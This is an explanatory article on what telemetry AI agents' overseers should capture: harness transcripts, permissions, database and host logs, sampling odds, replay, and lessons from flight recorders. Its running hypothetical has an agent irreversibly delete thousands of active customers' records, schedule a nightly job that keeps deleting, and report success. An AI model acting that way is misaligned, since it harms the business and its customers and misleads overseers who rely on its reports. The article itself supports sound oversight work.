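# Deciding in advance what an AI agent's telemetry must capture

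## What can be recorded when an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, query databases, search the web and answer customers. The model only produces text. A program called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. Telemetry is all the records that the harness and any system the agent touches produce automatically while the agent runs.

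Telemetry serves an agent's overseers, who are the people, teams or outside investigators responsible for knowing what the agent did. They often turn to it after something has gone wrong. By then, somebody has already chosen what to record while setting up the harness, the database and the machine, without knowing which failure would need explaining.

### How an agent runs

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a retailer asks an agent to delete the records of customers who have been inactive for three years, except those with unpaid invoices. Two hours later the agent reports success. The next morning, the staff who take phone orders cannot find the records of customers who bought something last week. The agent has deleted 12,400 records, including 3,100 that belonged to active customers.

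The run starts with a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a list containing general instructions, tool definitions, and a description of the agent's permissions and working folder, followed by the user's request. The model reads the list and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an outside action, such as running a command, with its arguments. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer. The model also writes intermediate text before acting, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The transcript is the ordered text of the whole run: instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies.

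Long runs complicate this. In the example, the agent asks a sub-agent how the database marks inactivity. The sub-agent runs the same loop in a fresh conversation, reads the company's notes, and replies that the column "last_login" holds the date. It leaves out the notes' warning that the column is blank for customers who order by phone. According to *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the AI company Anthropic's agent software, only a sub-agent's final response returns to the parent. The main conversation therefore contains one line about "last_login" and nothing about blank dates.

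A model can also take in only so much text at once. When a run nears the limit, the harness replaces its earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. In the example, it loses the rule about unpaid invoices. The agent then writes a script that treats a blank date as an old one, and runs it. It reads the result "12,400 records deleted", schedules the script to run every night and reports that the work is done.

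An overseer who starts from the missing customers doesn't know why they are missing. The sub-agent may have dropped a warning, compaction may have dropped a rule, or the agent may have had both in its context and still written a bad query. Each cause needs a different repair, and the overseer can choose the right one only if the right records exist.

### Where a record can be taken

The model provider, meaning the company whose servers run the model, receives every prompt and generates every word of the reasoning. Customers get less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, lists no setting that returns the raw reasoning. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, or accept the default on many models, which is an empty field. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer cannot read but passes back so that the model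 can continue. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text from developers. The provider may also be the only party with the complete, exact prompt, because in the setup that Bolin describes, OpenAI's server supplies the system message and decides the order of the opening items. But the provider has no independent view of the outside world, so when the harness sends it the line "12,400 records deleted", it has nothing to check that line against.

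The harness is the usual source of transcripts, and for most overseers it provides the richest single record. Tracing software commonly stores each timed step as a span, with a name, a start time, a duration and perhaps a count of tokens, the units of text a model processes. Linked spans make up a trace of the whole run. The software can also store the text of prompts, arguments and results, which is called content capture. Some products do this by default and others don't. Without content capture, the trace of the deletion might show only that a shell command ran for forty seconds and ended normally. With it, the overseer could also read the script, because the agent wrote it through a tool call.

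Much of the evidence about authorisation is also in the harness. Anthropic's software lets a developer approve chosen tools in advance, require a person's approval, leave the decision to a classifier model, or skip most approval prompts. When an agent deletes records from a database, an engineer may have approved that specific deletion or may have approved all database commands a week earlier. A reader cannot tell which happened from a transcript that omits both the permission setting and the approval.

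Harness records are coarse, however, because their smallest unit is the tool call. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents inside isolated virtual machines and logged the operating system's activity alongside the transcript. In one task, the agent had to find made-up references in a bibliography. One step in the transcript was a short piece of code, and the system log showed that it connected to the citation service Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles. Nothing was wrong with that step, but the retailer's script also appears in the transcript as a single command, even though it made thousands of deletions.

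The overseer needs the database's own records of the deletions. If the company has turned on the relevant logging, the database stores each statement, its time and the account that issued it, and a backup holds the rows as they were before. These records show environment state, which is the condition of files, databases, permissions and networks before and after the agent acts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. They also recommend recording how the agent got access, whether with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created. This would matter here because, if the agent used a password from the engineer's configuration file, the database log would attribute every deletion to the engineer. The transcript can also lack information about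 access and consent. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an agent operates a browser, a log made of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

Records can also come from the host machine, the computer on which the agent's commands run. Its operating system can log system calls, the requests through which programs start other programs, open files and connect to the network. Such a log covers every script the agent launches, whatever the transcript contains, but not every system call. To keep the volume manageable, Bühler and colleagues left out frequent calls, most of which act on a file or connection that is already open. A log without those calls would show the script connecting to the database, but not the query it sent.

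Host records also don't show an agent's purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between two kinds of tools. Those that record prompts miss what happens outside the agent's own program, while those that record system calls cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised one writing malicious code. When the two people reviewing the system reports from Bühler's team could not make out an agent's intent, they went back to the transcript.

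So the two kinds of record need joining, and the join can fail. Zheng and colleagues link a system event to a model response by checking whether the agent's program started the process, whether the event followed within a fraction of a second, and whether file names or commands match. The retailer's nightly job fails the first two checks. The machine's scheduler starts it hours after the agent has exited, and it deletes phone customers whom staff had just re-entered. No transcript covers that second deletion. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address such delayed effects by labelling every file the agent writes. A program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label and can be traced to the original request. They tried this on two cases and have not measured how often the labels are wrong. The slowdown looks tolerable. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on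 average, and AgentLoupe slowed a similar set by between 4.5% and 8%.

A network log lists which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. Traffic to the model provider is encrypted, so the log contains no prompts. AgentSight obtains them on the host by reading the text at the software library that encrypts it. In the case of the lost customers, a network log adds little beyond the times when the machine contacted the database. Its advantage is that it can be kept on separate equipment, so it survives if the agent damages its own machine.

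| Source of the record | What it would hold in the example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Full prompts, raw reasoning, the requested commands | What the agent had seen; why it acted |
| Harness | The request, tool calls and results, any reasoning summary, permission settings and approvals | What happened; most of what the agent had seen; part of why it acted; who authorised it |
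| Database | Delete statements, the account used, the rows before and after | What happened; what changed; whose access the agent used |
| Host machine | The script starting, files opened, connections made, the nightly job | What happened, including after the agent stopped; which local files changed |
| Network | Addresses, times and volumes of traffic | When the machine contacted the database |

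Each entry is available only if somebody turned the record on and kept it. Even then, it can be hard to reconstruct everything the agent saw, because its instructions come from several parties. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about tests of agents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, noting that the test, the harness and the model provider each contribute part of the input.

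Evidence of why an agent acted comes almost entirely from text the model wrote. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors such as training and harness code, contextual factors such as tools and instructions, and cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action. Reasoning traces are among the few records they match to all three. At the retailer, a trace might show whether the agent overlooked the blank dates or noticed them and took them for old accounts. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action, so a trace is good evidence of a motive but not proof.

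### What can be rebuilt later and what disappears

Some facts don't need to be recorded separately because people can work them out from other records. For example, anyone with a timestamped transcript can count the tool calls and calculate how long each took. Similarly, someone who has the script and a backup can run the query on a copy of the database and list the customers it removed.

Overseers can also use resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in a saved transcript, often with an edit, to see what it does next. The retailer could put the invoice rule back into the prompt just after compaction and restart the agent twenty times. If the agent then spares customers with unpaid invoices in nearly every run, the lost rule is a likely cause of that part of the damage. Resampling requires the model's complete inputs and access to the same model version. Ezell and colleagues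 also list runtime settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. Because resampling produces new behaviour, it shows what the model tends to do from that point, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did on the night.

Other facts are lost when the run ends. Agents often work inside a container, a temporary and isolated computing environment. The one OpenAI provides for its code-running tool expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then permanently discards the container's data, including anything held in memory, and leaves a snapshot of its metadata. If the retailer's script had kept its list of customers to delete only in such a container, the list would be gone well before anyone noticed that the customers were missing. The risk is greater when the harness runs in the same container as the agent's files because,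 in the words of Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, "when the container dies, the run dies with it". Anthropic's solution is to run the harness elsewhere and write the session to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't change or remove old ones.

Compaction belongs partly in each group. Developers can keep the original text, since Anthropic's software lets them run their own code just before compaction, for instance to archive the full transcript. The archive shows what the agent had read earlier, but the overseer also needs to know what was still in the model's context when it wrote the script. A readable summary would show this, but Bolin explains that compaction in Codex returns a list that includes an encrypted item carrying the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. The engineer could store that item but couldn't learn from it whether the invoice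 rule survived.

### Facts never recorded and facts never found

If the retailer had no backup and had left database logging off, the names of the 3,100 customers would be lost at capture, because no record of them would outlast the run. If the sub-agent's transcript, which contains the warning about blank dates, were saved on a disk but the reviewer read only the main transcript, the warning would be lost at retrieval. The two losses look the same to the overseer, since the explanation is missing in both cases. Only the warning can still be recovered, and only until the transcript's retention period ends and it is deleted.

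Retrieval can fail because summaries or redaction removed the line that matters. Sampling, which means keeping or reviewing only a chosen fraction of runs or steps, can also lose records. A team that discards the unsampled runs loses them at capture, while a team that stores everything and reads one run in a hundred may miss the relevant run but can still search for it later. A search can also miss relevant records, and the share it finds is called its recall. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of database deletion, which is rare enough that a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms, and they advise designing the search to miss as few real cases as possible.

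The retailer's deletion would be easy to miss. A search for the word "DELETE" among the commands the agent ran finds nothing, because the command only names the script. Extending the search to the files the agent wrote would catch it. If the agent had downloaded a ready-made script and run it without reading it, the transcript would never have contained the word, and no search of the transcript could have found the deletion.

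The customer holds the agent's encrypted reasoning, and the provider can decrypt it. Bolin notes that OpenAI keeps the decryption key even for customers whose agreements require it to retain none of their data. To learn why the agent treated blank dates as old, an investigator would need the retailer to supply the stored reasoning and OpenAI to decrypt it.

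## Reasoning about what to record before the failure is known

The retailer had to choose what to record before anyone had reason to think about blank dates or unpaid invoices. No theory can predict which failure will occur, but simple mathematics shows which lost information nobody can recover later.

### What later analysis cannot add

Let X stand for what happened in a run, R for the raw record of it, and S for a summary that somebody writes from that record alone. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, states:

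I(X; S) ≤ I(X; R)

I(X; R), the mutual information between the event X and the record R, is the average number of bits by which reading the record reduces uncertainty about the event. A summary of the record cannot contain more information about the event than the record itself.

Suppose the engineer sees two equally likely explanations for the lost phone customers. Either the company's notes never mentioned blank dates, or the sub-agent read the warning and left it out. The sub-agent's transcript would remove this one bit of uncertainty. The one-line reply about "last_login" would have been the same in both cases, so no person or model could work out from it alone which explanation is right.

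The theorem applies only if the writer of the summary had nothing but the record. A writer who also checked the database could include facts that the transcript lacks. The theorem is also about how much information a summary contains, not how easy it is to use, and an overseer with ten minutes will learn more from a good one-page summary than from 400 pages of transcript. A summary can even preserve everything relevant to a particular question if its writer knows the question, but nobody knows it before a failure.

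Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging methods commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, while fewer record reasoning or permissions. When reasoning is missing, some tools use a model to infer it from the agent's inputs and outputs. The inferred reasoning may suggest where to look, but it is a guess and adds no evidence about that run.

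*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about rules that a program can check against a log. Each check has three possible verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log cannot show which. If the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the verdict is always the third. Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 1,000 rows. A log with no field for approvals cannot show whether the agent broke that rule, even if it lists every deletion for ten years. Nian and colleagues rightly call this "not a deep result", but it means that adding more entries never makes up for a missing field.

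An empty field is also ambiguous. A blank approval field could mean that nobody approved the deletion or that the harness failed to log the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to distinguish these cases, and they treat the problem as open. An easy partial fix is for the harness to write "no approval requested" instead of leaving the field blank.

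Implicit execution tracing plants a faint statistical signal in each agent's wording as it writes, so an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage, even without logs. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, against at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The method is only an apparent exception to the inequality, because the signal is in the surviving text and someone had to plant it before the run.

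### Which facts to save first

If storage or attention is limited, a team can skip durations and other facts that it could work out later. It should give priority to recording what it can't reconstruct, such as an approval, the contents of a web page at 3 p.m. or the rows in a table before a deletion.

The model's output is one of the facts that nobody can recompute later. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits, and servers change that order as they group different numbers of users' requests together. The paper adapts a method from debugging tools, which is to record every input that could differ next time, including the model's output, and rerun only the ordinary code in between.

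*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thinking to documents and to an agent's stored memory. Recording a version number is enough when someone else keeps the versions. If there is no versioning, or if the agent can write to the memory, the harness needs to save the content. The paper also calls for recording the full context at each step, because text that an attacker planted may be there only briefly during the run and leave no trace afterwards.

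By this reasoning, the retailer would first record the model's inputs and outputs, the tool results, the permissions in force and the contents of rows before they are deleted. Token counts and speed charts are easier to collect but come later.

### Keeping a sample of runs

Saving every run may cost too much, so a team may keep only a fraction. Suppose the harness keeps each run with probability s, independently of the others, and k runs go wrong in the same way. It drops any one bad run with probability 1 − s, and it drops all k of them with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore:

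P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If seven of the retailer's clean-ups had the same flaw and the team kept 1% of runs, then 0.99^7 is about 0.932, and P is about 6.8%. To raise P to 95%, the team would have to keep about 35% of all runs, or keep 1% and wait for 299 bad runs. For a failure that happens once, P equals s.

This value of P assumes that each run is sampled independently. If the team instead samples by user, keeping or dropping all of a person's runs together, and one engineer started all seven clean-ups, P falls to 1%. Sampling parts of a run separately is worse. A harness that samples main agents and sub-agents separately at 1% keeps both parts of a given run once in 10,000 times, and one that keeps 90% of individual steps keeps all of a 50-step run about 0.5% of the time. If a team must sample, it should make one decision per run and apply it to everything the run started.

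The harness can decide whether to keep a run's complete record either when the run starts (head sampling) or when it ends (tail sampling). Head sampling uses fewer resources because the harness never writes the records it would discard, but the decision can't take into account anything that happens during the run. In tail sampling, the harness holds the complete record temporarily and then applies a rule, such as keeping all runs that ended in an error.

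That rule would have discarded the retailer's run, because the script finished normally, the database returned no error and the agent reported success. A rule that kept any run deleting more than 1,000 rows would have caught it, but somebody would have had to think of large deletions first. Suppose the rule flags a bad run with probability r, and the harness also keeps a random fraction s of the runs the rule doesn't flag. Each bad run is then kept with probability r + (1 − r)s. The value of r may be 0.9 or higher for failures the team foresaw, but it may be zero for a kind the team never imagined, in which case the chance of keeping at least one of seven bad runs is again 6.8%. Deciding at the end of a run whether to keep it therefore still requires a definition of "interesting", and only random sampling covers failures outside that definition.

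Recording that stops when the run ends can also stop too early. The retailer's staff noticed the damage the next morning, and the nightly job did more damage after the agent had exited. Pustozerova and colleagues list as an open question how much activity a log needs to cover before and after an incident.

A team can instead choose what to keep based on what the agent is allowed to do. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. The retailer could keep the logs of every run that has permission to delete customer records. It could do so knowing only that deletions matter, without predicting how one might go wrong.

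### What text, snapshots and changes would cost

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, found that complete run records averaged 76 kilobytes in a test of a recorder for agents, including the material needed to detect tampering. The 100 runs were short, with 130 model calls and 430 tool calls in total.

The table below is an example for a company with 10,000 runs a day. Only the 76-kilobyte figure was measured. The other sizes are based on the assumption that each run has a 10-gigabyte disk, copied before and after the run, and changes 20 megabytes of files and rows.

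| What the company keeps | Size per run | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Text record | 76 kilobytes | 277 gigabytes |
| Recorded changes, with old and new versions | 20 megabytes | 73 terabytes |
| Full disk snapshots, before and after | 20 gigabytes | 73 petabytes |

At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's records would cost about $6 a month for the text, $1,500 for the changes and $1.5 million for the snapshots. The ratios matter more than the exact figures. The text would have to be hundreds of times larger to cost as much as the recorded changes.

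It can become that large if the harness saves the whole conversation again at every call. In a run of 200 calls that each add 5 kilobytes, storing each new item once takes 1 megabyte, while storing the full input of every call takes about 100 megabytes. The harness can avoid the repetition by saving each item once and listing, for each call, which items the model received. After compaction, the retailer could see from that list whether the original message with the invoice rule was still there or a summary had replaced it.

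Recorded changes give most of the value of a snapshot if they include the old values. At an assumed kilobyte each, the old values of the 12,400 deleted records come to about 12 megabytes, which is enough to restore them. A log entry that only lists the deleted rows would be smaller but couldn't be used to restore them. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a working version of this approach for files. The system writes one record per model or tool call and saves the agent's working folder as a numbered version. To return to an earlier point, it restores the version saved then, without rerunning the commands. Such a system covers only the places it monitors, so a version history of the working folder wouldn't contain the retailer's customer table.

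### Storing a hash in place of the content

Some designs store a hash in place of content that is private or bulky. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from its hash. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a sample log entry for an agent that reads a file. The entry contains the file's path, the version of the policy that allowed the read, and hashes of the user's intent and the permission token. It keeps only a hash and the size (1,847 bytes) of what the agent read. They present the entry as an illustration, not a tested design, and say that hashing "would preserve auditability" while respecting limits on data collection.

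A hash is enough to answer some questions. If the retailer's notes are on a wiki that keeps every old version, an investigator can hash each version to find the one the sub-agent read, with the warning in it. Hashes can also confirm that two runs read identical text, or that nobody has altered a document since. But if the wiki overwrites old pages, the investigator can't use the hash to find out whether the text mentioned blank dates, or even whether the old page was nearly identical to the current one, because changing a single comma produces an unrelated hash. A model's reasoning and live search results usually exist nowhere else, so replacing them with hashes effectively deletes them.

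Hashing also protects the privacy of short content less than it seems to. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as nobody leaks the key.

Hashes are more useful stored alongside the content than in place of it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) uses the hash of each request to look up the stored reply. Nian and colleagues describe chained logs, in which a hash links each entry to the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. The chain can reveal tampering with existing entries, but not that an event was never recorded.

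### What an exact replay would need

An exact replay reruns the agent and reproduces its behaviour at every step. It requires the model version, settings and full inputs, as resampling does, plus the result of every tool call and the starting state of the environment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds parts of the harness that are easy to forget, such as the tool definitions, the code that interprets the model's replies and the rule for when to stop. The paper also lists both the settings the developer requested and those the harness sent, since they can differ.

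Customers of a hosted model usually cannot be sure of getting the same model version, because the provider may change the model's weights or how it routes requests without notice. In an October 2026 technical report on the same recorder, Seyedkazemi Ardebili concludes that running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Saving the random seed doesn't guarantee the same output either. *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact repetition only for a model on the investigator's own machine that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, it reports how often the replayed agent takes the same action.

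Most designs therefore replay stored outputs. *PACE* (2026), a system for controlling agents' use of tools, feeds the saved model outputs back through its own checks and counts a replay as successful only if every predictable field matches. It reports fresh calls to the model separately, as replications whose results may differ.

Telemetry needs to capture tool results as well as model responses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September study replayed ten recorded scenarios using saved model responses. None called a live model, but only two finished within the five-minute limit. The other eight stalled on network steps because the recorder hadn't substituted the saved tool results, so the replayed programs tried to reach real machines. According to the October report, the recorder now supplies saved results for some kinds of tools, but nobody has repeated the experiment.

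Saved tool results are also no longer enough once the investigator edits the run, as in resampling. If the retailer restores the invoice rule and the agent then writes a different query, the old log won't contain its result. *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for either an explicit rule for handling such unmatched requests or a frozen copy of the environment that resets between attempts. For the retailer, a backup of the customer table from before the run would therefore be more useful than a perfect list of old query results.

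Many investigations need less than this. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing how a result came about doesn't require the model to reproduce its output. For software work, it proposes keeping the version of the requirements, the state of the code, the task's configuration, the changes, the tool interactions and the results of checks, all linked to the version that the team accepted. Such records would show what the retailer's agent did, but finding out whether it would have behaved differently with the invoice rule in view still requires the model and the backup.

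### Three lists of fields

Three groups of researchers have used such reasoning to list what to record. Ezell and colleagues start from incidents in which agents cause harm. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, focus on attacks against agents. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) ask what a person would need to challenge an action and have it corrected.

| | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | Shi and DiFranzo |
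|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Complete, for the model and each part of the harness | Messages, tool arguments and responses, full context | The initiating request and the tool call |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | All reasoning tokens | Not named in the action record |
| Data and state | Tool state before, during and after use | All reads and writes, with the origin or version of outside data | Data the action touched |
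| Authority | Access requirements and how the agent gained access | Identity, chain of delegation, designed and actual autonomy | Permission scope, policy and escalation |
| Checks | Logs of filters and other safeguards | Trust boundaries between components | What validated the action |

All the lists include tool calls and, in different words, authority. They differ most on reasoning and on how far back the record goes. Ezell and colleagues ask for the logs of every model in the system, so in the retailer's case their list would preserve the sub-agent's reading of the notes. Pustozerova and colleagues would add the exchange between the two agents. They also separate the autonomy a design allows from what the agent exercised, which would show whether the engineer had approved this deletion or had given blanket approval to all database commands. Shi and DiFranzo's record would show who authorised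 the action, how far that permission extended and which policy applied, but not why the agent misread a blank date.

Short lists can also mislead. In their text, Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the full context, but the matching table entry covers only messages between agent and user. A team working only from the table might save the engineer's chat but not the summary that compaction produced.

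A list also gives the team something to check the record against. Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared recordings with the kinds of event each scenario should have produced and found that network calls, file events and human approvals were missing from every recording. A software fault had been discarding them without any error message. After repairs, the recordings still contained only 65% of the expected kinds on average, partly because the recorder could not capture some of them. Without a list written beforehand, an overseer could have taken the missing approvals as evidence that nobody had approved anything.

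### Everything, or a purposeful minimum

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs by default. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats "deep telemetry" as the raw material for improving a harness, which gives developers a reason to collect it even if nothing goes wrong. The case for full recording is that nobody can add a missing fact later or know in advance which facts will matter.

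Shi and DiFranzo would judge a record by what the people reviewing an action need, "not by the maximum telemetry a system can retain". They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only 6 clearly described where someone could stop an action, 2 how to reverse one, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. The sample favoured detailed documents, a single researcher did the main coding, and real systems may have controls that nobody has published. Still, the results support their claim that a company can keep excellent logs while nobody outside it can get a mistake corrected. Exhaustive logs also expose employees' work, customers' details and credentials to people who don't need them.

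*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs, which a developer uses during an incident, from audit records, which are for someone who comes much later, may have only partial access, and must establish what the system did and under whose authority. It proposes one record per decision, to which each layer of control adds what it did.

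The advocates of a purposeful minimum are right about authority, and Nian and colleagues' result shows why. Recording "everything" tends to mean recording whatever passes through the harness, which leaves out an approval the engineer gave in a meeting or a company policy about who may delete records. A team could store every token and still not know who authorised the deletion. Linking each consequential action to a permission and a policy version adds little overhead and provides this information, which storing more text would not.

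The minimum is less useful for finding causes. Shi and DiFranzo would set the amount of evidence according to an action's risk, so low-risk, read-only actions may need very little. At the retailer, the sub-agent's reading of the company's notes was such an action, and the warning about blank dates was lost at that step. A policy that recorded deletions thoroughly and reading lightly would have documented the damage in detail without showing its cause. Classifying actions by risk works for foreseeable harm, but a failure may originate several harmless-looking steps earlier.

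The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because keeping a record and disclosing it are separate decisions. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses, and warn that an attacker might provoke an incident just to force confidential material into a report. Shi and DiFranzo themselves propose a common action record, with different views of it for developers, auditors and affected people. Ezell and colleagues would keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins.

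Given the storage estimate, most companies should keep the full text of every run for a limited time, with tightly restricted access, and keep a smaller record of consequential actions and their permissions for longer. Both records should leave out live passwords and access tokens, because anyone who can read a stored token may be able to act as the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens in their list, but a keyed hash is enough to show which token the agent used. Even without these credentials, the full text contains private material that investigators may never need and that an intruder could steal before it expires.

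## How aviation and software engineering chose what to record

The United States has required airliners to record a specific list of measurements since the late 1950s, and has lengthened the list mainly after crashes that investigators could not explain. Most programmers have no such list and decide for themselves which events their software will log.

### How the flight data list grew

A flight data recorder stores measurements, called parameters, in a case built to survive a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) traces the idea to a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s. Regulators issued recorder rules twice in that decade but withdrew both because no suitable device existed. A 1957 rule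 succeeded. Early recorders scratched each measurement as a line on metal foil. The foil moved so slowly that the record of a whole accident could take up a tenth of an inch.

| Rule | Aircraft covered | Parameters required |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Large airliners flying above 25,000 feet | Altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration, over time |
| 1972 | Designs approved after September 1969 | The same, plus pitch, roll, engine thrust, flaps, controls and others |
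| 1987–88 | Older designs already flying | 11 |
| 1987–88 | Airliners built after October 1991 | 28 |
| 1997 | Airliners built before October 1991 | At least 18 to 22, depending on equipment |
| 1997 | Airliners built after August 2002 | 88 |
| 2008 | Boeing 737s built after August 2000 | 3 more, for a list of 91 |

The 1972 rule depended on when an aircraft was designed, so airlines could keep buying new Boeing 737s that had to record only the parameters on the 1957 list. The NTSB spent decades asking for more parameters, and Grossi writes that the FAA repeatedly gave cost as its main reason for refusing. The 1972 rule's longer list had also become dated by 1987, when the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* described it as a product of "the foresight available in 1969".

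Two Boeing 737 crashes exposed the gap. In March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 rolled right and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. In September 1994, USAir flight 427 rolled left and dived near Pittsburgh, killing 132. The United recorder stored the four measurements of 1957 and when the pilots pressed the microphone button. The USAir recorder stored six more parameters, which the airline had added ahead of a deadline. Neither stored the position of the rudder or the pilots' pedals, so investigators could not tell from the data whether the rudder had moved or whether a pilot had moved it.

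According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), the list of required data reflected the accidents of earlier decades and the capacity of the recorders. Many of those accidents involved wind shear, overrunning the runway on takeoff, or flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The rules therefore covered the aircraft's performance, such as its speed and height, but largely left out how its controls were moving.

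A longer list of parameters helped investigators that same autumn. When an ATR 72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994, its recorder held 98 parameters, including the position of the ailerons, the wing panels that make an aircraft roll. The NTSB identified the key events within hours of receiving the recorder and issued urgent recommendations within days. The comparison isn't controlled, because the accidents were different. But the NTSB had also investigated 12 lesser incidents in which 737s rolled or their rudders moved unexpectedly. The recorders held none of the relevant data, and investigators had little evidence beyond the crews' memories.

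The old rules also let an airline record either the pilot's control or the surface it moved, as long as one could be derived from the other. In the 737 investigations, the NTSB found that some failures could move the surface independently of the control, so the derivation was reliable only while the aircraft worked normally. The advice to skip facts that an overseer can work out later has a similar limit. For example, the retailer could rerun its script on a backup to list the deleted customers, but the list would be reliable only if the script had behaved the same way on the night of the deletions.

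The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) therefore required both, over the objections of the aircraft maker Embraer. The FAA had also begun to require every parameter that airlines could collect cost-effectively, rather than only those that past accidents had shown to be necessary. Another manufacturer, Avro, complained that the list seemed designed around one type of aircraft with a small number of accidents. The FAA conceded that it could look that way but replied that the parameters involved functions of all aircraft.

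Even 88 parameters left out part of the 737's rudder system. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that flight 427 had crashed because its rudder swung as far as it could go, and asked for three more parameters. Two concerned the yaw damper, a device that moves the rudder without pilot input, and one concerned the standby rudder system. The FAA proposed the change that year and finished the rule nine years later, according to its account in the Federal Register (2008). By then it had ordered airlines to replace the original rudder system on every 737 in the US fleet. The FAA dropped older aircraft from the rule because upgrading some of them would have cost an average of $425,000 each. The aircraft still covered had been recording the three parameters since they left the factory, so the rule made no aircraft record anything new, though it did stop airlines from switching those parameters off.

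### Parameters that were on the list but missing

A rule could require a parameter without ensuring that investigators would get it. The FAA's 1987 rule *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* cites a review of accident and incident files from January 1983 to February 1986. In 37 of the foil recorders (48%), at least one parameter had stopped working properly before the accident or incident. Nobody had noticed these failures, much as nobody noticed the software fault that discarded human approvals in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recordings of agents.

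Investigators could also have trouble reading the data that had been recorded. After USAir flight 5050 ran off a runway at LaGuardia in 1989, the NTSB asked the airline how to convert the recorder's raw numbers into measurements. The airline relied on an automated process supplied by the manufacturer and did not have the formulas readily available. Investigators had to get them from someone else, as the retailer would have to do with the key to its encrypted reasoning.

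Recorders also depended on the aircraft for electrical power. Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after its crew reported smoke, and both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the impact. Grossi describes the crash investigation as one of a long series that suffered because recorders lost power. The NTSB asked for a separate supply that would run the voice recorder for ten minutes, and in 2008 the FAA required one on new aircraft.

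Investigators have sometimes replaced missing flight data with records designed for other purposes. Fire destroyed the flight data tape from Lauda Air flight NG004, a Boeing 767 that broke up over Thailand in 1991. The voice recording pointed to a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Investigators then removed memory chips from the engine controllers, which stored fault messages for maintenance separately from the flight recorder. The chips held records of faults in the left engine's reverser, with altitude, airspeed and thrust values that partly replaced the lost data.

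### From 30 minutes of cockpit sound to 25 hours

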